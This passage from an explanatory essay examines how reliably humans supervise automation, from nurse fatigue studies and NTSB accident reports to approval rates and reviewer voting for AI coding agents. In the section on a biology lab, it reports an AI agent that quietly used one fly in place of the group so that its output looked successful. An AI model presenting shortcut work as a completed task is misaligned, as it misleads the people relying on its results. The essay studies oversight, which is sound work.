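A Swedish medical advice line allowed a much cleaner comparison. Nurses there rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"), and callers reach them in a nearly random order. In the afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift take calls from the same queue as nurses who have just started. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compared these two groups. The nurses finishing their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four.

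Before seeing the data, the researchers predicted that tired nurses would choose higher urgency, the safer option, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of call. They tested both predictions in the overlap between shifts and by comparing calls just before and just after a break. The full dataset had 231,076 calls, but the largest of these tests used 9,648.

Nurses rated urgency 0.07 points higher near the end of a shift (d = 0.05, interval −0.002 to 0.10), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (interval 6% lower to 20% higher). Around breaks, both differences were the opposite of what was predicted. Andersson and colleagues report that, in every test, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

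The figure of 22 overstates the evidence. This ratio, a Bayes factor, depends on which effects are likely under the rival hypothesis. Here, a difference of ten points was unsurprising under that hypothesis, although the scale is only four points long, so any realistic result would have counted against it. The researchers had planned to detect differences of about 0.28 points. If differences of roughly that size are likely under the rival hypothesis, the higher urgency ratings near the end of a shift are about as likely with an effect as without one. The other three tests still favour no effect.

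Six extra hours of work probably changed nurses' urgency ratings by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse like the one in the parole rulings. But nobody checked whether the ratings were correct, and tired nurses could have made more errors in both directions without changing their average rating. The software that guided their assessments may also have protected them from the effects of fatigue.

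Andersson and colleagues' data also show that a researcher who measures fatigue by time of day, as many earlier studies did, could easily find decision fatigue that isn't there. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring at midnight are probably sicker than those who ring in the morning, and ordinary clinics are closed then, so the increase may not mean that nurses grew more cautious as the day went on.

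Some earlier studies with better measures did find an effect. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a similar line in Scotland. It was one of several studies suggesting that health staff become more cautious the longer they go without a break. The Swedish nurses showed no such change around their breaks. The Swedish result deserves more weight because the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, but differences in training or software could also explain why the two studies disagree.

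### What approval rates can show about people supervising AI agents

Companies that run AI agents have more records of people at work than most researchers could get, but the figure they quote most often, the share of permission prompts that users accept, is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93% for its coding agent, and the company later gave a figure of 97%.

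A careful developer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous requests that the developer approves, and f the share of harmless requests that the developer refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm

The approval rate alone can't determine the miss rate, m, because p and f are also unknown. Suppose two developers each handle 10,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous.

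| | Careful developer | Inattentive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 48 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 252 | 297 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 4% | 94% |

Most requests probably deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although an AI model classified the actions and could not always distinguish real ones from simulated ones.

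The missing number is m, which the experiment with planted commands put at 86%, though for paid testers in an artificial project. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, but it is less direct. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and only 3% of individual requests, which Anthropic presents as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may well do so, but a developer can also reject a plan because another design would be better, and there is rarely a comparable reason to refuse a command that lists files.

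Harmful actions sometimes got past manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with an automated check. These percentages don't apply to all sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

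No person may ever have seen some of those actions. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. The rules also affect the approval rate, which covers only the requests that still reach a person. If developers' rules allow only safe commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, and a careful developer should refuse a larger share of them.

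#### Experienced users

People hand over more control as they get used to an AI agent. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. If we look only at approvals, people seem to become careless with experience.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Over five months, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean there is less to correct.

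The interruptions are weak evidence of good oversight, though. A developer who no longer approves each step has more reason to interrupt, so some increase would occur even if attention stayed the same. Developers interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but an interruption can't stop a command that wipes a database in under a second. The users with 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

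### How scientists check agents in practice

Unlike usage statistics, fieldwork can show what people look at when they check an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. People there mostly reviewed the work after the agent had finished, using its outputs and logs.

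In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

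A supervisor who checked only the output would have approved this work, and anyone recording the outcome would have counted it as a success. The same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer with another set of flies.

Checking every step is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reviewing the log at an ordinary reading speed would take about half an hour, probably longer than answering the question by hand.

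The laboratory's lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, used a quicker check for a task about walking. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so when their positions are plotted, one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the analysis began. The check takes a few seconds but requires knowing how flies walk.

It can also miss mistakes that leave the plot looking plausible. For example, two programming languages that the laboratory uses number video frames differently, one from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this will attach every label to the wrong frame, but the plot will still look plausible. Ryo knew about this error and could look for it, but others like it would be easy to miss.

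The scientists also tried to prevent errors with detailed instructions. Very detailed instructions left the agent little to work out for itself, which made its success less meaningful, and writing them took work that delegation was supposed to save. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions that let it choose its own method, but the detailed ones cost more to run.

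These are a few cases from one laboratory, so they can't give a miss rate. The team's job was to look for faults in agents, which should have made them more thorough than scientists who just want a result, yet even they accepted the fruit-fly answer at first.

### Why work and the laboratory give different results

Part of the difference comes from who controls the pace. A five-second lapse covers about three items in a laboratory task with 40 items a minute, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist decides. Such a lapse may only delay the decision, unless the radiologist is in the habit of pressing the key for "normal" without looking.

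Breaks also hide a decline that would appear without them. The Swedish nurses averaged almost five minutes between calls, including time to write up the case, and had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks. In Mackworth's experiments, half an hour's rest restored detection. If staff show no decline under these conditions, the breaks may be the reason, so an employer couldn't use the result to justify removing them.

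Experience could also lower detection. English screening readers must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, so they already know that cancers are rare and may start every batch with a strict criterion for flagging a case. Their detection rate could then be low but steady throughout each batch, and laboratory studies would overstate the effect of time on task and understate the effect of rarity.

Stakes and feedback probably help as well. Every month, each English screening centre reviews cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and readers audit their results against those of their peers. A volunteer who misses a double jump of a clock hand faces no such review. Developers who supervise coding agents have a lot at stake but rarely get systematic feedback on what they approved.

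Screening readers are also a selected group. They have passed formal training and kept a demanding job, and those who find long sessions unbearable have presumably left. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which experienced closed-circuit television operators were less prone to a decrement. This selection makes screening results a poor guide to the performance of people who supervise a new tool only because it has arrived in their office.

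Unrecorded misses are a more basic difficulty, because they can make any workplace look safer than it is. Breast screening has unusually good records. In the United Kingdom, screening detects 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 2.9 per 1,000 are found between rounds. If readers had overlooked all of the cancers found between rounds, they would have missed a quarter of the total. The true share is uncertain, because some of these cancers grew after the screening and some that readers overlooked aren't found until the next round.

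Most jobs have no next round that shows people what they missed. Airports plant false threats in baggage partly because a screener who lets a real weapon through may never hear about it. When an agent sends a password to a stranger's server, people may not discover the theft until months later, and by then it could be hard to trace to one approval among thousands.

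## Accident investigations

When a worker misses something and a serious accident results, investigators may spend a year or more reconstructing what happened. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often does this work. It is an independent federal agency that names a probable cause and recommends changes. Four of its investigations involve people who were supervising automation. In one, the supervisor had a few seconds to notice the danger, and in another, the supervisors had about 34 hours.

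### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an L-1011 airliner with 176 people on board was preparing to land in Miami when the green light that would have shown the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades to sort out the problem. Seven minutes later the aircraft hit the swamp, and 101 people died.

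The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) reconstructs those minutes from the voice and flight data recorders.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min 8 s | The captain tells the first officer, who is flying, to engage the autopilot |
| 5 min 4 s | The captain sends the second officer below the cockpit to look at the nose wheel |
| 4 min 48 s | The aircraft starts to lose 100 feet, which a pilot corrects about 30 seconds later |
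| 3 min 16 s | The captain and first officer begin a two-minute discussion of the light's jammed lens |
| 2 min 40 s | Engine power starts to fall in steps, and the final descent begins |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its altitude, and nobody comments |
| 32 s | A controller, whose screen has just shown 900 feet, asks how things are coming along |
| 7 s | The first officer says they have done something to the altitude |
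| 5 s | The first officer asks whether they are still at 2,000 feet |

A pilot could accidentally switch off the autopilot's altitude hold by pressing on the control wheel with 15 or 20 pounds of force. The NTSB thought the captain might have done so while turning to speak to the second officer. The autopilot would then have kept the nose at a steady angle, and any reduction in power would have made the aircraft sink. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots deliberately reduced the power, perhaps to correct the speed while relying on the autopilot to hold the altitude.

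The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent throughout. The crew had a mental set about the landing gear, although the aircraft's only fault was two burnt-out bulbs in the indicator light. Even in the last question, the first officer assumed the aircraft was at 2,000 feet. Players in the chess experiments looked at the board and saw only what fitted their idea, whereas these pilots apparently didn't look at the altimeters at all. The second officer and an off-duty maintenance specialist were working on the same light, so four people gave little more protection than one.

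The website This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972* gives the cause as "pilot error". The NTSB also held that the crew had failed to monitor the instruments and that the captain had failed to make sure somebody did. However, it described the accident as the cumulative result of several small deviations from procedure, and some of the problems it found were outside the cockpit. Eastern didn't allow pilots to use the autopilot mode that the aircraft had slipped into, so they had little chance to learn how light a touch could disturb it. Controllers had no procedure for warning a crew about its altitude.

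### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At about 10:25 the next evening it ran aground ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

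The cable to the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose within an hour of departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. It beeped briefly and showed the letters "DR" in small type, but kept displaying a latitude and longitude that looked as exact as before. The autopilot steered by those figures for the rest of the voyage. The error grew by about half a mile an hour, so the position never jumped in a way that might have made someone suspicious.

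The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the figures from the GPS display, so the plotting couldn't reveal that the display was wrong. A second receiver, which used land-based radio signals, was working and would have shown the true position. The officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and didn't compare its position with the GPS position.

On the last evening, the officers also explained away evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane should have been and took it for that one, but it marked a wreck several miles from the lane. The officer on the next watch never saw the second buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it, because the display showed the ship on course. By then, the display's false reassurance had produced a mental set that shaped how the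 officers interpreted other evidence.

A momentary lapse can't explain an error that lasted 34 hours. Every change of watch brought a fresh officer to the bridge, which should have been a good safeguard, but each officer consulted the same display, so their failures to notice the error were almost completely dependent on one another.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with the company's failure to prepare them for it. The system could lose its main source of information almost silently, and the company had not trained the officers to notice. The NTSB also faulted the system's design.

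### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was looking down towards a phone at the bottom of the centre console and looked up about one second before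 the impact. A car at 39 mph travels 57 feet in that time. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The operator had stopped watching the road, and had not been misled by a wrong idea or a faulty display. The NTSB concluded that the phone had been a distraction throughout the trip and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In an early interview, however, the operator told the NTSB that the phones had not been in use and that the glances down were to monitor the self-driving system's display. If that had been true, the accident would have been a case of bad job design, because supervising the software would have required looking away from the road.

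Uber's decisions had left it relying heavily on this one operator. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. It had designed that software to rely on the operator to brake in an emergency. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had no adequate way to counter automation complacency.

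Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but its statement of probable cause puts the operator's failure to watch the road first and lists Uber's procedures, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. A court's judgment of one operator doesn't show whether another, alone in the same car with nothing to do, would have behaved any better.

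### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on approved highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of what the drivers were doing, because a camera tracked their eyes.

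In San Antonio on 24 February, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a lit, nearly empty highway. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at directions to a charging station on the console screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each glance for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software rated the driver as attentive throughout, because its count restarted whenever the driver looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds.

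Unlike the Uber operator, this driver still glanced at the road. His glances were probably long enough to confirm that the car was in its lane but too short for him to notice that the vehicle ahead wasn't moving. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and may well have believed it.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, the driver's eyes pointed forwards throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and a photograph taken two seconds before the crash shows what looks like a phone in the driver's hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators held a phone in that position in a similar car, the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield. The driver was also going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At 45 mph, the stopped cars would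 have been in view for almost eight seconds instead of five.

Ford had designed the cars' cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because sensors at that range can mistake a sign or bridge for a car and trigger unnecessary braking. Ford had therefore set a very conservative criterion for the system and relied on the driver to catch what it missed. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit. The San Antonio driver's car had covered nearly 12,000 miles, but ordinary driving in moving traffic would rarely have revealed the limit.

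A Ford spokesperson, quoted by KTVZ, pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about the design. For example, Ford let drivers turn off automatic braking while using BlueCruise and use the system hands-free in work zones. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on the investigation. Blaming the driver conflicts less with the investigators' account here than it did in Tempe, since the NTSB also put the driver's impairment first. But the San Antonio driver made much the same error and showed no signs of intoxication.

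### What a second look would have done

These accidents differ most clearly in whether telling the supervisor to look again would have helped. On Flight 401, one look at an altimeter would probably have been enough, since the first officer began to question the altitude within seconds of noticing a change. In Tempe, the operator reacted within about a second of looking up. On the Royal Majesty, another look at the display would have made the officers more confident in the wrong position, so they needed a different source of information and a reason to consult it.

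The time available is therefore a poor guide to how easy an error is to catch. The ship's officers had more than 20,000 times as long as the Uber operator, but most of their checks compared the display with itself.

### Harmless lapses and hindsight

Because accident reports leave out the times when people did the same thing and nothing happened, even a very consistent pattern in them says little about risk. Suppose that drivers were looking away in a share s of crashes and for a share q of all driving. Then looking away multiplies the risk of a crash by

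[s/(1 − s)] / [q/(1 − q)]

If s is 90%, the risk is 81 times as high when q is 10%, nine times as high when q is 50%, and no higher when q is 90%. The crash files alone can't show how much the risk rises, because they supply s but not q.

The BlueCruise report contains a few hints about q. In one study of partly automated cars on ordinary roads, drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver had used the automation for 37 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Hand contact with the wheel is a poor measure of attention, but such lapses are evidently very common. They are also nearly always harmless, which teaches people that looking away is safe. The Uber operator had been distracted for most of a 19-minute trip before the crash.

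The report also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only collision warnings and emergency braking. This comparison does take into account driving in which nothing went wrong. It neither supports the claim that the automation makes driving safer nor shows that complacency has made driving more dangerous overall.

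Crashes involving partial automation are hard to count. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 to the US government and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla's cars mostly report their crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. The gap between the companies probably reflects record-keeping at least as much as safety.

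Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators interpret evidence. People who know how something ended tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The NTSB concluded that Flight 401's crew did not hear the chime, but the recording shows only that nobody mentioned it. It also concluded that the San Antonio driver relied too much on the automation, though people look at navigation screens when driving manually too. Studies of many drivers make overreliance a likely explanation, but they can't confirm that it explains what this driver did.

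Investigators can also be too quick to rule a cause out. Flight 401's captain had a brain tumour that could have narrowed his field of vision. The NTSB dismissed the tumour as a factor because his family and colleagues had noticed no problems, although an expert had testified that such tumours grow too slowly for the patient or the people around him to notice any change.

The best protection against hindsight is to look at how people who didn't know the outcome acted in the same situation. In both BlueCruise crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford came upon the same stopped vehicle and swerved around it, although the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. So the hazards were visible to at least some drivers. But two drivers are too few to estimate how many others would have failed to see the vehicle in time and hit it.

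The controller whose radar showed Flight 401 at 900 feet is harder to judge. The display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps, the crew answered the controller's question calmly, and the controller was handling five other aircraft. The NTSB suggested that everyone in the system has a duty to warn others of an apparent danger. But most controllers who saw such a reading had probably been right to wait for the next sweep, and accident reports don't include their cases.

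## Calculating how much protection human supervisors give

A reliability calculation starts from everything the supervisor handles, so it includes the occasions when a lapse did no harm, which accident reports leave out. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a supervisor checks each one before it runs. With reviewer A's hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.05, the supervisor stops 45 of the harmful actions, lets 5 through, and refuses about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones.

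The five missed actions are the residual risk, the harm that remains despite the check. Lapses on one action in five would lower the hit rate to 0.72, as in the earlier calculation, and let 14 harmful actions through. This would be hard to detect from the record of refusals, because false alarms would also fall, to about 398, and one refusal in 12 would be justified with or without lapses.

### How false alarms can lower the hit rate

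Even with a hit rate of 0.90, 11 out of 12 of the supervisor's refusals are mistaken, because harmful actions are so rare. A supervisor whose suspicions keep proving unfounded will probably want more evidence before refusing again. Suppose the supervisor raises the criterion until the false-alarm rate is 0.01, with sensitivity (d′) still at 2.93. The hit rate then falls to 0.73, and about 14 harmful actions get through, as many as with the lapses. Yet the supervisor's judgement seems to have improved, because false alarms drop from 498 to about 100 and more than a quarter of refusals are now justified.

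False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) warns nuclear risk analysts that a high number of nuisance alarms may cause operators to overlook relevant ones. If refused actions go to a senior colleague, that person sees about 543, of which 45 are harmful. If the colleague wrongly allows 10% of those 45, another four or five harmful actions get through, which nearly doubles the residual risk.

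### Adjusting error rates for fatigue

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at particular tasks. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power plants. SPAR-H, a method for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from a basic error probability, such as 0.001 for pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst multiplies this by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and fitness for duty. Fatigue counts as "degraded fitness", which has a multiplier of 5, so a tired operator's error probability for pressing a button rises to 0.005.

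Plain multiplication breaks down when the basic probability is large. Five times 0.30 is 1.5, which can't be a probability. For such cases SPAR-H has a correction, which for a miss rate m and a combined multiplier F is

adjusted miss rate = mF / [m(F − 1) + 1]

The correction multiplies the odds of a miss, m/(1 − m), instead of the probability. For the supervisor who normally misses 10%, multiplying the probability by 5 gives a miss rate of 50%, or 25 harmful actions let through, while the correction gives 36%, or 18. Analysts use the correction only when the uncorrected result would exceed 1, so they would use 25 here. But the choice of formula alone changes the result by seven harmful actions, which suggests that neither number is very reliable.

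The "degraded fitness" category is also very broad. According to Whaley and colleagues, it covers long duty hours, fever, cold medicine that causes drowsiness, overconfidence and distraction by bad news, and all of these get the same multiplier. The experiments on sleep loss and long watches suggest that drowsiness lowers a supervisor's sensitivity, whereas a long watch mostly makes the criterion stricter and lapses more frequent. A single multiplier on the error probability can't represent either change properly, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

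Whaley and colleagues also state that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. An analyst who applied this to the English breast-screening readers would have predicted a decline that the trial of 1.2 million women didn't find. Analysts therefore need to know something about the particular job before they decide whether to apply a fatigue multiplier.

### Adding a second checker

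If two people each miss 10% of harmful actions and either of them can stop an action, the joint miss rate depends on how often they miss the same ones. The usual way to estimate this comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out for nuclear plants. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five have the same form. Among the signals that the first checker misses, the share that the second also misses is

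a + (1 − a)m

Here m is the second checker's miss rate when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence. In effect, the second checker automatically repeats a proportion a of the first one's misses and judges the rest independently. THERP's formula for moderate dependence, (1 + 6m)/7, corresponds to a = 1/7, and its formula for high dependence, (1 + m)/2, corresponds to a = 1/2.

| Dependence | a | Second checker's miss rate after the first has missed | Both miss | Harmful actions let through, of 50 |
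|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 5 |

Dependence between checkers matters more when the checkers are good. Two people who each miss one signal in a thousand would both miss one in a million if their errors were unrelated, but about 144 in a million under moderate dependence. Moderate dependence limits the improvement from adding a second checker to a factor of seven, however careful that checker is, and high dependence limits it to a factor of two.

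Whaley and colleagues give another reason to distrust figures as low as one in a million. A man in his forties has roughly that chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an error probability that small leaves out events at least as likely as the error. They suggest never setting a single error probability below one in 100,000.

A SPAR-H analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering whether the same people do both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them. Whaley and colleagues think these factors matter mainly as signs of a shared mindset, a wrong understanding of the situation that lasts from one task to the next. They therefore want analysts to justify any dependence between separate events, though THERP assumes it between the small steps of a task.

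An analyst who counted people and hours on the Royal Majesty would have greatly overestimated the protection from each change of watch, because the officers relied on the same display. Asking where each officer's information came from would probably have revealed this.

Under another SPAR-H rule, dependence is at least moderate for the third error in a series of checks and at least high for the fourth. Analysts had been applying this rule too widely, so Whaley and colleagues restricted it to people who check work over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters. Two people who know and trust each other and don't use a form are likely to be dependent.

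### The data behind the dependence formulas

Nobody documented a technical basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. Yang and Park report that the THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Swain and Guttmann considered their error probabilities adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". This is a much weaker claim than that two checkers will miss 2.3% of signals. In 2021 the NRC published a newer approach in which the analyst works out how one failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

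Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence from experimental data. Students operated a simplified nuclear simulator through a reactor start-up, and the researchers looked at pairs of steps where a student might fail both. For the eight pairs they list, a ranges from 20% to 100%, always above THERP's figure for moderate dependence.

These estimates are extremely uncertain because each pair has only 12 to 16 trials, and both steps failed in only one or two of them. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed one step and then the next. The list also has no pairs without a joint failure. Such a pair would have given an estimate of zero, so if the researchers left any out, dependence looks stronger than it was.

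The researchers also had to assume how often students would fail the second step if the steps were independent. They used SPAR-H's rate of 0.001, although the same students failed some steps in as many as a third of trials. In one pair of steps, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second. The resulting estimate of a is 20% if the assumed error rate is 0.001, but only 11% if it is 0.10. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one person doing successive steps, so it is very weak evidence about two people checking the same action.

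### When a majority vote makes misses more frequent

Companies that label data for AI systems often have several people judge each item and accept the majority's answer. If each of three reviewers independently misses a share m of signals, the majority misses

3m² − 2m³

For reviewers who miss 10%, this is 2.8%. But once m exceeds one half, the majority misses more than a single reviewer does.

People can miss many signals even when those signals are not extremely rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students practised with feedback, then worked without it, and knew what share of the cells in each block was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average,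 a severe case of the low-prevalence effect.

Combining these judgements by majority vote raised the miss rate, which kept rising as the number of judgements per cell increased from one to seven. At 25% and 50% prevalence, voting reduced misses as expected. By the formula, three independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% would together miss 51.6%, so the vote itself adds few misses. The greater danger is that a company would pay for the extra reviewers and believe it was much safer.

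#### The field experiment

Epping and colleagues then tested some corrections with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled. A third of the images users saw came from a separate set with feedback, in which either 20% or 50% of the cells were cancerous. Some users answered yes or no to whether a cell was cancerous, and others used a slider to give the probability.

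When feedback matched the true 20% prevalence, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the noncancerous ones. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, bringing the two rates much closer together, as a looser criterion would. However, the balanced set also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more cancerous cells.

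Probability ratings helped mainly when the researchers combined them. With 20% feedback, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while averaging nine probabilities missed considerably fewer. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a user who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be cancerous from one who thinks it is 2% likely.

The researchers also recalibrated the ratings, which means correcting them to match how often cells with a given rating really were cancerous. They used the formula

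ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original rating and p′ the corrected one. The number α makes ratings more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers estimated both from the images with known answers.

With 20% feedback, correcting each person's ratings separately raised the individual miss rate to 58%, and averages of nine corrected ratings still missed about 55%. These averages were systematically too low. In one example, roughly three-quarters of the cells with an average rating between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Recalibrating the averages as well moved many of these cells above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

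Image-recognition models trained on the various labels showed much the same pattern. For example, those trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of cancerous cells, so a bias in human reviewers can persist in software that later replaces them.

The drop to 9% is impressive, but it required many images with known answers that closely resembled the unlabelled ones. A company supervising coding agents would have to plant harmful commands or collect real ones to get comparable examples. The miss rates also depend on the researchers' decision to count a cell as cancerous only when its estimated probability of being cancerous was above 50%. That cut-off is right when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off for accurate probabilities is 2%. A lower cut-off could have caught many of the missed cells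 without a second correction, though with more false alarms.

### Letting any reviewer raise an alarm

A company can stop an action whenever any reviewer objects, instead of taking a vote. The table compares the two rules for the 10,000 agent actions, assuming that reviewers make errors independently and that each has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rule | Harmful actions let through if each reviewer misses 10% | Harmful actions let through if each misses 51.1% | Harmless actions refused |
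|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 | 25.6 | 498 |
| Majority of three | 1.4 | 25.8 | 72 |
| Any one of three | 0.05 | 6.7 | 1,419 |

With good reviewers, a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, so it is a good choice when the two are about equally serious. Letting any reviewer stop an action catches far more harmful actions, and it still helps when individual reviewers miss more than half of them, but false alarms nearly triple. Even with the better reviewers, only one refusal in 29 is justified, and whoever sorts through the refusals may soon stop taking them seriously.

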